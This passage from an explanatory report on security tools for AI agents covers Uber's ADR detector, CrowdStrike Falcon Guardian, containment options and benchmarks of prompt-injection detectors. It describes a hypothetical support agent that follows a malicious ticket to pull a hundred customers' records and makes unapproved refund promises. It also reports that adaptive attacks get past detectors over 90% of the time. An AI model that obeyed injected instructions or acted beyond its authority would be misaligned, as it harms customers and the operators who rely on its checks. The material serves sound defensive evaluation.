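A second model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the tests, investigates the sessions that triage passes on. It works as an agent itself and can consult three sources through MCP:

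- The source code of a tool, to find out what the tool really does. A parcel tracker's description might mention only parcel numbers while its code copies home addresses to another server.
- A collection of threat intelligence, which describes known attack techniques and the signs of each.
- Uber's security policies, including whom each applies to.

The investigating agent chooses which sources it needs. It may check only the policies for a simple read, but all three sources for a file write. Li and colleagues separated triage from investigation because fully investigating every session would cost too much. The weakness is that an attack cleared in triage never reaches the investigating agent.

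To prepare the detector for attacks it hasn't met, Li and colleagues built the ADR Explorer, which runs offline before deployment. One agent invents variants of known attacks, another tries them in a sandbox, and a third saves the useful discoveries as guidance for the investigating agent. The Explorer scores each variant with

F = ε × σ × τ^α

where ε measures how far the attack gets, σ how natural it looks and τ how much damage it could do. Uber sets α to 1.2, which gives extra weight to damage. Suppose that each factor runs from 0 to 1 and that two variants of the malicious ticket both reach their goal. A discreet one scores 0.9 for naturalness and 0.5 for damage, while a blunt one scores 0.4 and 1. With α at 1, the discreet ticket would win by 0.45 to 0.40. With α at 1.2, its score falls to 0.39 and the blunt ticket comes out just ahead.

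In each round, the best variants survive and produce new ones. Li and colleagues make sure the process ends by keeping the share that survives, times the number of new variants per survivor, below 1. If a quarter survive and each produces three variants, 100 attacks become 75, then about 56. The Explorer recombines known attacks, so it may never find a technique that differs from all of them.

ADR sends alerts to a queue for human analysts but doesn't stop the agent. The sensor runs once an hour, so the session may have ended long before anyone reads the alert. If sessions are spread evenly through the hour, the sensor collects an action half an hour after it happens, on average.

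### Before the action or after it

This delay mattered most for leaked credentials. Li and colleagues found that secrets had often left the company before an alert appeared, and that analysts had too many alerts to review by hand. Cursor and Claude Code introduced hooks in late 2025, and Uber used these hooks to scan prompts before they reached the agent.

The scan looks for known key formats and for text with high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the characters are, without using a language model. Sixteen identical letters have an entropy of 0 bits per character, while sixteen different characters have 4. Random keys usually score higher than ordinary words of the same length. If the scan finds a likely secret, it can block the prompt. Li and colleagues say that such simple checks work for secrets but fail when the verdict depends on what a tool does or what company policy allows.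 Uber's immediate blocking therefore covers only secrets in prompts, and its broader detector still finds problems after they happen.

CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian combines three layers on employees' computers. In the product's announcement, chief executive George Kurtz says that it stops threats "before they can cause harm", but its documentation supports this claim for only some of the layers.

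The first layer is the Falcon sensor, which CrowdStrike's customers already use to watch for ordinary intrusions. It records which programs an agent starts and which files and other resources they use. It can also block unapproved agents, but that doesn't help when an approved agent reads a malicious ticket.

Network inspection, the next layer, intercepts traffic between AI applications and their providers on Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's technical guide, *Network Inspection*, AIDR only logs what it detects there and doesn't block or change anything, although the company's product page advertises "visibility and enforcement" for this layer. AIDR also ignores file attachments and doesn't receive events larger than 1 MiB.

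The hooks can intervene before a tool call. CrowdStrike lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor among the supported agents. For these, the claim of interception during execution is accurate in principle, if the check detects the problem and the administrator has set it to block. If customers run the software without a policy, it only keeps records.

A database called Agent Graph connects the three layers. When the coding agent reads login keys after being asked only to summarise a ticket, the sensor records the program that opened the keys and its outside connection, and the hook records the request and the tool call. Agent Graph links these records so that an analyst can trace the stolen keys back to the ticket. CrowdStrike limits this link to supported agents, so a home-made script may leave only the sensor's record.

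The endpoint layers would not cover the shop's support agent if it runs on a cloud service, because it would not be running on an employee's computer. CrowdStrike lists cloud workloads as "coming soon". Until they are covered, the shop would need to connect Guardian through its own code, a gateway or the agent platform.

There is little time to check a call before it runs, wherever the check takes place. Copilot Studio allows one second. NAND Research reports that CrowdStrike claims to answer in under 100 milliseconds. In Li and colleagues' tests of ADR, triage alone took 2.3 seconds on average and a full investigation almost 30, so its judges would be too slow for Copilot Studio's interface. A company that uses that interface has to rely mainly on rules and small models before the call and run slower judges afterwards.

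The platform sets that limit. A customer who has waited two hours for a reply won't notice another 30 seconds, so if the shop controls the agent's code, it can hold each email until a slower judge has read it. The delay would be much more annoying in a coding agent that makes dozens of calls in one session.

### Ways to stop an agent

Once a tool has reached a verdict, it can respond in several ways, and each is costly if the verdict is wrong.

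| Response | Cost of a false alarm at the shop | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Block the call | The customer gets no answer until an employee steps in | Earlier calls on the same ticket |
| Redact data | The agent works with missing information and may pick the wrong order | Copies that left before the check |
| Ask a person | The reply waits while an employee reads a harmless case | A leak that the employee approves by mistake |
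| Revoke the credential | Work on every ticket stops until staff restore access | Theft of data the agent has already sent |
| Isolate the machine | Everything else on that machine loses its connection | Data that has already left it |

Blocking a single call does the least damage when the alarm is false. According to Microsoft's preview documentation for Copilot Studio, the agent stops immediately after a block and notifies the user. At the shop, that user may be the attacker, who would learn that his wording had failed and could try another.

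The checker may also fail to answer. According to Microsoft's guide for developers, Copilot Studio runs the tool if no reply arrives within a second. CrowdStrike's guide to the same interface describes a setting that lets administrators choose whether to allow or block the action. A system that allows the action without a reply is "fail-open", and one that blocks it is "fail-closed".

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) tests a version of this choice in a system of five e-commerce agents. When attackers forged monitoring records, 18.4% of the attacks got past a fail-open system and 1.3% got past a fail-closed one. But the fail-closed system lost 8.2% of its availability because it refused high-risk operations that it couldn't verify. The shop could reasonably let the agent read a ticket when the checker is down,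 but not send an email.

Redaction removes the sensitive part and lets the rest through, but not every observation point supports it. In Copilot Studio, a checker can only allow or block the entire call. If an administrator sets CrowdStrike's rule to redact customers' addresses from an email sent by a Copilot Studio agent, the software reports the addresses but lets the email go out with them still in it. To stop the email, the administrator has to set the rule to block.

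Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as promising a refund. It works poorly for large numbers of doubtful alerts, because an employee who has approved twenty harmless emails may not read the next one carefully. Analysts at Uber labelled about half of ADR's alerts as false positives.

The shop needs to revoke a login if an attacker may have copied it, because blocking the agent doesn't stop someone from using the login elsewhere. If the agent misused a login that stayed inside its database tool, the shop can block the agent and keep the login. Isolation goes further and cuts off the whole computer. Techzine describes how CrowdStrike's endpoint software lets a security team do this after tracing suspicious AI activity to the program behind it. Isolation makes sense for a laptop on which an agent is running an attacker's script, but much less sense for a server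 that also handles the shop's payments.

In early September, a CrowdStrike executive told SiliconANGLE that the company didn't yet have a "kill switch", at least not in the form customers might expect. CrowdStrike has since added one to its gateway that, according to its later product page, cuts off access to chosen models and providers. Switching off one type of agent is still "coming soon", so a customer that used the switch against a single rogue agent would also stop its other agents that reach the same model through the gateway.

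Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. Wang, Singhal and colleagues give the example of a trading agent halted halfway through a trade, which leaves the bank exposed to losses. At the shop, the agent might have marked a ticket as answered but not yet sent the reply. The researchers therefore propose four levels of containment. Staff first watch the agent more closely and approve its riskier decisions. Next, they let it finish its current task but not plan new ones. Then they remove particular tools or make them read-only. Finally, they move the agent into a simulated environment, where its tool calls have no real effect.

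Pathak and Jain automate a similar escalation, from 0 (allow) through alert, flag and redirect to 4 (quarantine, which includes revoking the agent's access to tools). Their formula is

level = min(4, base + ⌊violations ÷ k⌋)

where the base depends on the seriousness of the latest violation, the count covers a recent period, and k sets how quickly the response escalates. If k is 2, a violation with a base of 1 leads to an alert on a clean record and to level 3 when the agent has four recent violations. When Pathak and Jain allowed only "allow" and "deny", the share of legitimate operations that the system wrongly acted against rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because borderline cases that had earned a warning now led to a refusal. The shop would still need to block a first attempt to send out a hundred addresses, so serious violations should start at a high level.

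### One ticket from record to response

Suppose the shop has built checks into the support agent's code but hasn't yet limited what the agent's database credential can access. The malicious "account check" ticket arrives at 10:02.

1. The code saves the ticket's text, its number and the signed-in account of the person who wrote it.
2. A classifier scores the text. The request sounds like office routine, so the score stays below the threshold and the ticket goes to the agent.
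3. The model follows the attacker's instructions and proposes a query for a hundred customers' records. The code holds the query and attaches the ticket number.
4. A fixed rule compares the accounts in the query with the account behind the ticket. They don't match, so the verdict is a violation, whatever the ticket's wording.
5. The code blocks the query, stops work on the ticket and alerts an analyst. The model never receives the addresses.
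6. The analyst reads the ticket, confirms the attack and searches other tickets for the outside mailbox it names. No data left the database and the login stayed inside the tool, so the shop doesn't have to warn customers or replace the credential.

If the shop checked only emails, the query would succeed and the model would receive a hundred addresses. A rule about recipients could still block the email, but the shop would also have to check changes to the database, because the attacker could also get the addresses through their account page. If the checker was fail-open and took longer than a second, the email would go out.

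If the shop relied on hourly logs like Uber's, the sensor might not collect the session until 11:00. A judge could connect the ticket, the query and the email within a minute, and an analyst could then disable the agent and quarantine similar tickets. But by then the attacker would have had the addresses for almost an hour, and the shop would have to warn a hundred customers.

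## How well do these tools work?

A detector can miss an attack or raise an alert about harmless work. Researchers measure the first failure with recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches, and the second with the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on both of these rates and on how common attacks are. Attacks are usually far more common in tests than in real use.

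### Uber's tests of its own system

Li and colleagues tested ADR, the system that monitors coding agents at Uber, on their own benchmark, ADR-Bench. It has 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 harmless. The malicious tasks cover all 17 techniques in the researchers' framework. GPT-4 wrote some of the harmless tasks as variations on existing ones. The agent makes an average of 28.5 tool calls per task, so the detector has to find the harmful step in a long record of ordinary ones.

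They ran LlamaFirewall and ALRPHFS on the same tasks, along with GuardAgent, which has a language model check the agent against 47 security policies.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 42) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 260) | Cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 seconds |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 seconds |
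| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 seconds |

Every ADR alert was correct, while at least two-thirds of the other detectors' alerts were false. But Li and colleagues built both the detector and the benchmark, and ADR can look up threat intelligence organised by the same 17 techniques they used to write the attacks. When they removed the threat intelligence, ADR's recall fell from 67% to 59%, still well above that of the other three detectors. They have published the benchmark, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

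ADR's recall varied widely by tactic. It caught all 5 attempts to bypass security controls, all 4 attempts to disrupt a service, 13 of 19 attacks involving initial access and execution, and 5 of 9 attacks that corrupted data or decisions. It caught only 1 of 5 cases of permission abuse, the tactic closest to the shop's problem, where the support agent's login allows every harmful call. These groups are very small, so the recall estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 72% for 1 catch in 5, and from 48% to 100% for 5 in 5.

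Removing ADR's access to company policies barely changed the results. Li and colleagues suggest that most attacks in ADR-Bench break obvious security rules. The support agent's forty refund promises wouldn't break such rules, so the benchmark is weak evidence about whether a detector would catch them.

Triage, the quick first check, settled 40.7% of the tasks without a full investigation. This saved time but missed attacks, probably about five, that a full investigation would have caught. When Li and colleagues sent every task to the investigating model instead, recall rose to 80.5%, but the system flagged two harmless tasks, and the averages rose to 28.1 seconds and $0.031 per task. (A recall of 80.5% fits 33 of 41 attacks rather than 42, so the two runs may not have covered exactly the same tasks.)

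Dropping triage would add only about $70 a day in computing costs if Uber's 10,000 daily sessions cost as much as the benchmark tasks. False alarms would be a bigger problem. At a rate of two in 260 tasks, Uber's analysts would have to read about 77 more false alerts every day.

Li and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. Other researchers wrote the benchmark, so it was not designed to favor ADR. ADR caught all 38 attacks and flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks. LlamaFirewall caught 37 attacks but flagged 21 harmless tasks, ALRPHFS caught 32 and flagged 3, and GuardAgent caught 27 and flagged 8.

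AgentDojo's attacks are easy to recognise. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) found that five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of recorded AgentDojo runs where the attack worked and in none of the harmless runs. A simple text search for those phrases could therefore score almost perfectly. A high score on AgentDojo doesn't show that a detector would notice an attack worded as an ordinary request for an "account check".

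### Alerts in daily use

At Uber, human analysts review ADR's alerts. They labelled 34% as real problems, most often exposed credentials, and 17% as correctly flagged but not malicious. The other 49% were false positives, largely from complicated sessions, such as an agent working through a large codebase. Li and colleagues point out that many of these were cautious referrals rather than clear mistakes, though an analyst still had to read each one.

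The number of attacks that ADR misses is unknown because analysts see only the sessions it sends them, not the ones it clears. ADR did detect two staged attacks at Uber, an internal hacking exercise and the reproduction of Agent Flayer, but two detections are weak evidence of its recall.

It may seem contradictory that ADR raised no false alarms on the benchmark while about half its alerts at work were false. Both results are possible because harmless sessions vastly outnumber attacks at work. If a detector with recall r and false positive rate f monitors A attacks and H harmless sessions, then

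precision = rA ÷ (rA + fH)

With many harmless sessions, even a tiny f can produce more false alerts than real ones.

ADR raised no false alerts on the benchmark's 260 harmless tasks, but that sample is too small to rule out, at 95% confidence, a false positive rate of up to about 1.15% (one-sided; the two-sided limit is about 1.4%). If the true rate were 1.15%, ADR would still get through 260 harmless tasks without a mistake about one time in twenty. At that rate, 10,000 daily sessions would produce about 115 false alerts.

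Suppose that ten of those 10,000 sessions were attacks. Each detector's ADR-Bench results would then lead to roughly the following numbers per day.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 10) | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| ADR, if its false positive rate is zero | 7 | 0 |
| ADR, if its false positive rate is 1.15% | 7 | 115 |
| ALRPHFS | 4 | 1,310 |
| GuardAgent | 2 | 1,150 |
| LlamaFirewall | 2 | 1,540 |

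ADR's precision could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 100%. For half of its alerts to be right, it could raise only seven false alerts a day, a false-alert rate of 0.07%. To show a rate that low, researchers would have to run about 4,300 harmless tasks without a false alert. The ten attacks are an assumption, since nobody knows the real number. The calculation also assumes that the benchmark's harmless tasks are typical of Uber's sessions, but the false alerts about large codebases suggest that real work is harder to judge.

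Most published tests avoid this problem by including many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that examine agents' activity. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Abbasi and colleagues then calculated what share of several detectors' alerts would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks. One detector, LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With an open Llama model, it flagged 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17% of the harmless ones, so only about one alert in ten would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% and 3.8%, and about a third of the alerts would be correct.

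For detectors of overreach, the share of alerts that are right also depends on how common the problem is. *StepShield* (2026) tested detectors on agents that take unauthorised steps. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. Because 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, about 60% of the judge's alerts were right. If only one session in a thousand were rogue, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be right. A detector that used fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue cases but flagged 78% of the harmless ones, which makes it useless at either rate.

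### Narrow checks

Uber's hook for catching secrets in prompts did much better than its general detector. It flagged 212 different strings in hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 of them were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. The number of credentials it missed is unknown.

The hook's task is easier because an employee who pastes a key into a prompt usually isn't trying to disguise it. Still, the result suggests that a company can safely automate blocking when it can define exactly what to block.

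Pathak and Jain tested their own system on a task with similarly clear rules. Their five e-commerce agents handled 5,000 synthetic operations, 5% of which broke a rule, for instance by sending European customers' data to the wrong region. The system prevented 98.3% of violations and wrongly acted against 0.9% of legitimate operations. A setup that only recorded activity and displayed it on a dashboard prevented 27.1% of the violations.

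Pathak and Jain chose both the violations and the rules, so the 98.3% figure doesn't apply to violations that nobody anticipated. If violations were also rarer, at one in a thousand operations instead of one in twenty, only about 10% of the system's interventions would be justified.

### The same detector on different data

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested whether a security team can use published scores to choose among fifteen openly available prompt-injection detectors, which screen text before an agent reads it. Liu first ran the tool calls that correctly solve the tasks in two agent benchmarks without any attack, so every flagged result was a false alarm. Liu then planted malicious instructions, ran the calls again and counted how many of those instructions the detectors caught.

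Liu tested the detectors on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA. τ-bench simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline, so it is closer to the shop's support agent than AgentDojo is. BIPIA is an older benchmark with instructions hidden in emails, tables and programming advice. The table shows four of the detectors. The first two columns use each detector's default setting. For the other three columns, Liu adjusted the setting on each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless text.

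| Detector | Harmless results flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless results flagged, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

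PIGuard had the best score of the fifteen on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Liu traced this to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 BIPIA texts. The attacks in the test were new to PIGuard, but they appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables as its training data. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks, and Liu's search of its main sources of agent data found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on tool results with planted instructions, which resemble what an agent reads.

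False alarms add up over a task because an agent reads several tool results. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless results in AgentDojo, and 59.8% of the tasks had at least one false alarm. If each alarm stopped the agent, most tasks would fail even without an attack. In one case, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

The false positive rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, but a detector's rate on ordinary web pages and emails didn't predict its rate on tool results. Liu therefore advises teams to test detectors on the output of their own agents. The shop could do this with little effort by running a few thousand past tickets and order records through a detector and counting the alarms. Someone would first have to check that the old tickets were harmless.

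Abbasi and colleagues found a similar problem with detectors that look at the whole record of an agent's session. None of the detectors they trained on one synthetic benchmark could tell hijacked from harmless AgentDojo runs better than chance, although the same designs worked when trained on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which they didn't train on either benchmark, still ranked the AgentDojo runs well, but it raised many false alerts.

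New tools also caused more false positives. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools a detector had learned, the false positive rate of one simple model rose from 19% to 66%. A company that gives its agents new tools every month should therefore repeat its tests, even if the detector hasn't changed.

A test can also give a misleading false positive rate if its harmless examples are too easy. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.98 out of 1, but it still flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts about security. They chose these texts to be difficult, so a shop should expect a lower rate on ordinary tickets. But a customer's report of a suspicious email might well trigger an alarm.

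*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports that a detector raised false alarms in 41.2% of 4,160 ordinary sessions, where the agent's memory held only harmless facts. This corrects the false positive rate in the study's first version, which was based on sessions where someone had poisoned the memory but a defence had prevented data theft.

### Attackers who adapt

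All the results so far come from fixed sets of attacks. A real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again, so Liu treats the detection rates in that study as upper limits. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, and only one included attackers who adapted to the detector.

Detectors do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences, including four prompt-injection detectors. Their automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues, in a separate study, got past each of eight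 defences against indirect injection more than half the time.

Newer defences also failed to stop most adaptive attacks in a test on agents that browse websites, reported by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing into a fake sign-in page, before a defence raised an alarm. Averaged over the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also read the page's code.

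One of the defences Zhang and colleagues studied was WARD, a model that checks web pages for malicious content. Its developers had trained it on attacks designed to get past it, and *WARD* (2026) reports a 0% attack success rate when they used it to protect agents on an existing benchmark. Zhang and colleagues later tested it with different attacks, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only the 0% would have far too much confidence in the product.

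Some developers report good results against adaptive attacks too. *PIShield* (2025) reports that its detector missed few of the injections its developers had optimised to evade it. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports low error rates against an automated attacker that learned from its successes. These results are encouraging, but the developers chose the attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that a failed attack can't prove a defence is robust, because a stronger attacker may still succeed. For most of the defences they defeated, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero.

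The figures of 90% and above come from tests that were difficult for the defender. The automated attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, and Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker up to ten rounds against each defence. A stranger who writes to the shop would learn much less from each ticket, and the shop could block his account after the first few tickets. But if the shop used a detector that anyone can download, he could practise against it in private.

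### Detectors as one layer

Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Many attackers may only copy known attacks, and the better detectors in Liu's study catch most of those.

Suppose the shop receives 100 malicious tickets in a year, 90 copied from the internet and ten written by someone who has studied the shop's detector. If the detector catches 80% of the copies and 10% of the rest, it stops 73 tickets and lets 27 through. That is a worthwhile reduction, but one successful ticket can leak a hundred customers' addresses, so the shop needs a second defence that works when the detector fails.

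A second detector is a poor backup for the first, because an attacker who adapts can look for wording that gets past both at once. Their failures therefore aren't independent, and two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks can together miss more than the 1% expected if they were. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

A check on what the agent does with the text is harder to evade by rewording the text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only setup that didn't fail used ordinary program code to check each reply before sending it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

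That result probably doesn't extend to every kind of harm, because a program can search a reply for a particular secret much more easily than it can recognise an unauthorised promise. The shop's closest equivalent to that search is the fixed rule that compares the accounts in each query with the account behind the ticket.

### Commercial products and posture tools

These studies are of limited help to a company choosing a commercial AIDR product. ADR is Uber's own system, and Liu left out commercial detectors that run as closed online services. Nasr and colleagues tested one commercial service, Google's Model Armor, but it filters text and, unlike Falcon Guardian, doesn't monitor an agent's files, programs and tool calls. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the test wasn't fully independent of Google. Results for a text filter don't show how well a product with several layers would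 work, since it might do better or simply produce more alerts.

A buyer can ask a vendor how many harmless sessions its test included and how many false alarms they produced. "No false positives" means much more after 50,000 sessions than after 50. The buyer should also ask who wrote the attacks, whether they adapted to the product, and whether the product was set to block or only to report.

Posture tools are meant to prevent incidents, so they need a different kind of test. The tests of Agent Detector and AgentFlow measured whether software could find agents and dangerous paths, which is an earlier step. Neither study tracked whether organisations had fewer incidents after using such a tool.

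There is still good reason to expect some benefit from posture tools, since a repair such as restricting what the support agent's database login can access works even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. But a posture tool only helps if it finds a fault that the staff would have missed and they then fix it.

Comparing incidents at companies with and without posture tools could easily mislead. Companies that buy them may have more agents to protect, or better security staff. They may also notice more incidents because they keep better records, which would make the tools look harmful. A fairer study would give the tool to randomly chosen departments first and stage the same attacks in departments with and without it.

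The shop can run a small version of this test. It could send the malicious "account check" ticket to a copy of the support agent filled with invented customers, restrict what the agent's database login can access, and send the ticket again. A model may follow an instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, so the shop should send the ticket many times with each level of access and count how many customers' records the agent retrieves.

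## What do they add to older security tools?

An organisation that deploys an agent usually has security software already. The shop may scan its cloud account for unsafe settings, run protective software on its servers and collect its logs in one place. Whether it should also buy AI-SPM or AIDR depends on how much of the support agent's access and activity those tools cover.

### What older posture tools already find

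AI-SPM overlaps with four older kinds of tool:

- Cloud security posture management (CSPM) scans cloud accounts for dangerous settings, such as a storage folder open to the public.
- Data security posture management (DSPM) locates sensitive data and checks who can reach it.
- SaaS security posture management (SSPM) checks the settings and connections of rented business software, such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365.
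- Cloud infrastructure entitlement management (CIEM) compares the permissions that people and programs hold in a cloud account with those they use.

The table shows what each could find out about the support agent before anyone narrowed its permissions.

| Older tool | What it can already find | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CSPM | The cloud service that runs the agent, and whether its address is public or its logging is off | The agent's instructions and tools |
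| DSPM | A database of customers' home addresses, and a login that opens all of it | The fact that a language model uses the login and reads text from strangers |
| SSPM | The agent's connection to a rented ticket or email service, and the rights that come with it | What the agent does with the tickets it reads |
| CIEM | Permissions that the agent's cloud account holds but has never used | How much access one ticket requires |

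Sellers of AI-SPM acknowledge the overlap. Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* (2024), a product launch, describes AI-SPM as taking elements from DSPM, CSPM and CIEM and adapting them to AI. A company launching a product would normally stress what is new about it, so the admission is some evidence that the overlap is real. But Palo Alto Networks was also selling AI-SPM as part of a platform that included older tools, which gave it a reason to present them as related.

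In one example from the launch post, the tool finds customers' personal details in training data that a researcher keeps in cloud storage. This is ordinary DSPM work. In another, an internal chatbot with access to protected intellectual property is made public by mistake. A CSPM tool could find the public address and a DSPM tool could find the protected data, but AI-SPM adds the connection between them.

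*AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM) in Focus*, a guide from the data security vendor BigID, distinguishes AI-SPM from older tools more sharply. It says CSPM can detect a cloud misconfiguration, while AI-SPM identifies risks such as overprivileged agents. But the guide also lists excessive permissions among the faults that CSPM finds, and a cloud scanner can read an agent's permissions as easily as any other program's. The guide's comparison of AI-SPM with DSPM is more convincing. A DSPM tool may report that a database contains customer data, and AI-SPM can then help determine whether agents are using that data.

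Many of the faults are familiar too. An MCP server without a login is an exposed web service, of the kind Zhou and colleagues could find through general internet search engines. An API key in an MCP configuration file is a leaked secret, and security teams already have scanners that search code for leaked secrets.

In *AI Security Market Report*, published by the analyst firm Latio, Berthoty (2025) writes that this kind of existing access gives established vendors a "significant advantage" in AI posture. Their products already connect to customers' cloud accounts and scan what runs there, so looking for AI packages, models and exposed interfaces is a logical next step. Berthoty also expects scanners that already list a program's packages to add AI bills of materials. He considers older vendors weaker at covering the whole path from data engineering to a deployed model, including the notebooks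 data engineers work in.

Berthoty's posture chapter is mostly about models and data, and established vendors were slower to cover agents. Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Update* claims that no major cloud security platform had a dedicated view of agents before the company added one to its own. The company's *Securing the AI Ecosystem from Data to Runtime* lists inactive agents and identity risks among the things the product reports. If the claim is right, customers of the large platforms did lack such a view, but Palo Alto Networks could start to provide it by updating a product its customers already owned.

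### Where older posture tools fall short

A cloud scanner doesn't reach agents on employees' computers. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The vendor found MCP servers that were missing from companies' central inventories. Developers probably use MCP more than other staff, so the share across a whole company would be lower.

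SSPM tools can list an agent's connections to business software, but not the data that passes through them. Help Net Security's *Vorlon adds forensics and response to secure AI agents* (2026) reports a survey of 500 US security leaders in which 86.8% of security teams could not see what data AI tools exchange with business software. Vorlon, which ran the survey, sells a product to fix this. The survey also found that 99.4% of organisations had at least one security incident involving business software or AI in 2025, so the survey probably counted very minor events.

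A less obvious weakness of CIEM is that it can miss access that is broader than any one task needs. Suppose the database takes its permissions from the agent's cloud account. The support agent never needs to delete an order, so a CIEM tool would correctly flag its unused right to do so. But over a year the agent may read almost every customer's record, each time for that customer's own ticket. That leaves no unused read access for the tool to flag, even though no ticket required more than one customer's record.

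An AI-SPM tool that compared permissions with past use would make the same mistake. Either tool therefore needs a rule from the shop that limits the agent to one customer's records per ticket.

Some security specialists consider permissions the wrong thing to measure. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026) reports a conference talk by Ben Hanson of Zenity, who compared privilege to a volume knob and agency to a mixing board with eight sliders, including context, intent and authority. He argued that companies can't secure agents without governing their agency, and that nobody yet knows how to do that. The comparison explains why an agent with correct permissions can still promise an unapproved refund. But it is a poor argument for buying a new scanner, because scanning settings can't measure an agent's intent.

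AI-SPM's most distinctive addition is connecting an agent's permissions with the text the agent reads. Cloud security platforms could already trace an intruder's route from a public address to a database. The support agent's attack path also depends on who writes the tickets, which none of the four older kinds of tool is designed to record. A posture tool has to treat the contact form as a way to influence the agent, even if the form has no security flaw.

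These additions justify new checks but don't require a new kind of product. A cloud scanner that already reads the shop's account and code has most of the access it needs, and its vendor can add rules for agents. A separate tool makes more sense if the shop's staff build agents on platforms the scanner can't connect to. Before buying one, the shop could ask its current vendor to list the support agent's tools, the data each tool can reach, and the people whose text the agent reads.

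### What older detection tools already catch

AIDR overlaps with five older kinds of tool:

- Endpoint detection and response (EDR) watches programs, files and connections on computers, and can block them.
- Identity threat detection and response (ITDR) looks for misuse of accounts, such as a login from an unfamiliar country.
- Data loss prevention (DLP) searches outgoing messages and files for sensitive data.
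- A web application firewall (WAF) screens requests to a website for signs of an attack.
- Central log analysis, usually called security information and event management (SIEM), gathers records from many systems and searches them for suspicious patterns.

Suppose the shop has all five when the malicious "account check" ticket arrives, and the support agent still has its original permissions.

| Older tool | What it can record of the attack | What it lacks |
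|---|---|---|
| EDR | The agent's program contacting the database and the email service, as it does all day | The ticket, and the tool calls that followed from it |
| ITDR | The agent's usual account logging in from its usual server | Any sign that a stranger's text directed the account |
| DLP | An email containing a hundred customers' addresses | Whether the recipient has a right to them |
| WAF | A polite message that arrives through the contact form | What the model will do after reading it |
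| SIEM | A query that returned a hundred records, if the database logs it | The ticket behind the query, unless the shop logs that too |

DLP software set to stop any email with more than 20 customers' addresses would block this one, whatever the model had read. A SIEM rule for large queries would also raise an alert, though only after the agent had retrieved the data. But an attacker could stay below both limits by asking for ten addresses in each of ten tickets.

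Overreach would be harder for the older tools to detect. The agent's forty unapproved refund promises each go to the right customer and contain nobody else's data, so nothing in them would trigger the DLP software. The SIEM might flag the search for forty orders, but an analyst would still have to find out whether anyone had asked for it.

### A week of endpoint records

EDR software already blocks some of what agents do on employees' computers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines activity started by AI agents, using seven days of records from the company's Windows software in June 2026. Counted by machines affected, 56.2% of the hits on blocking rules involved access to credentials, and 28.8% involved running suspicious code or commands.

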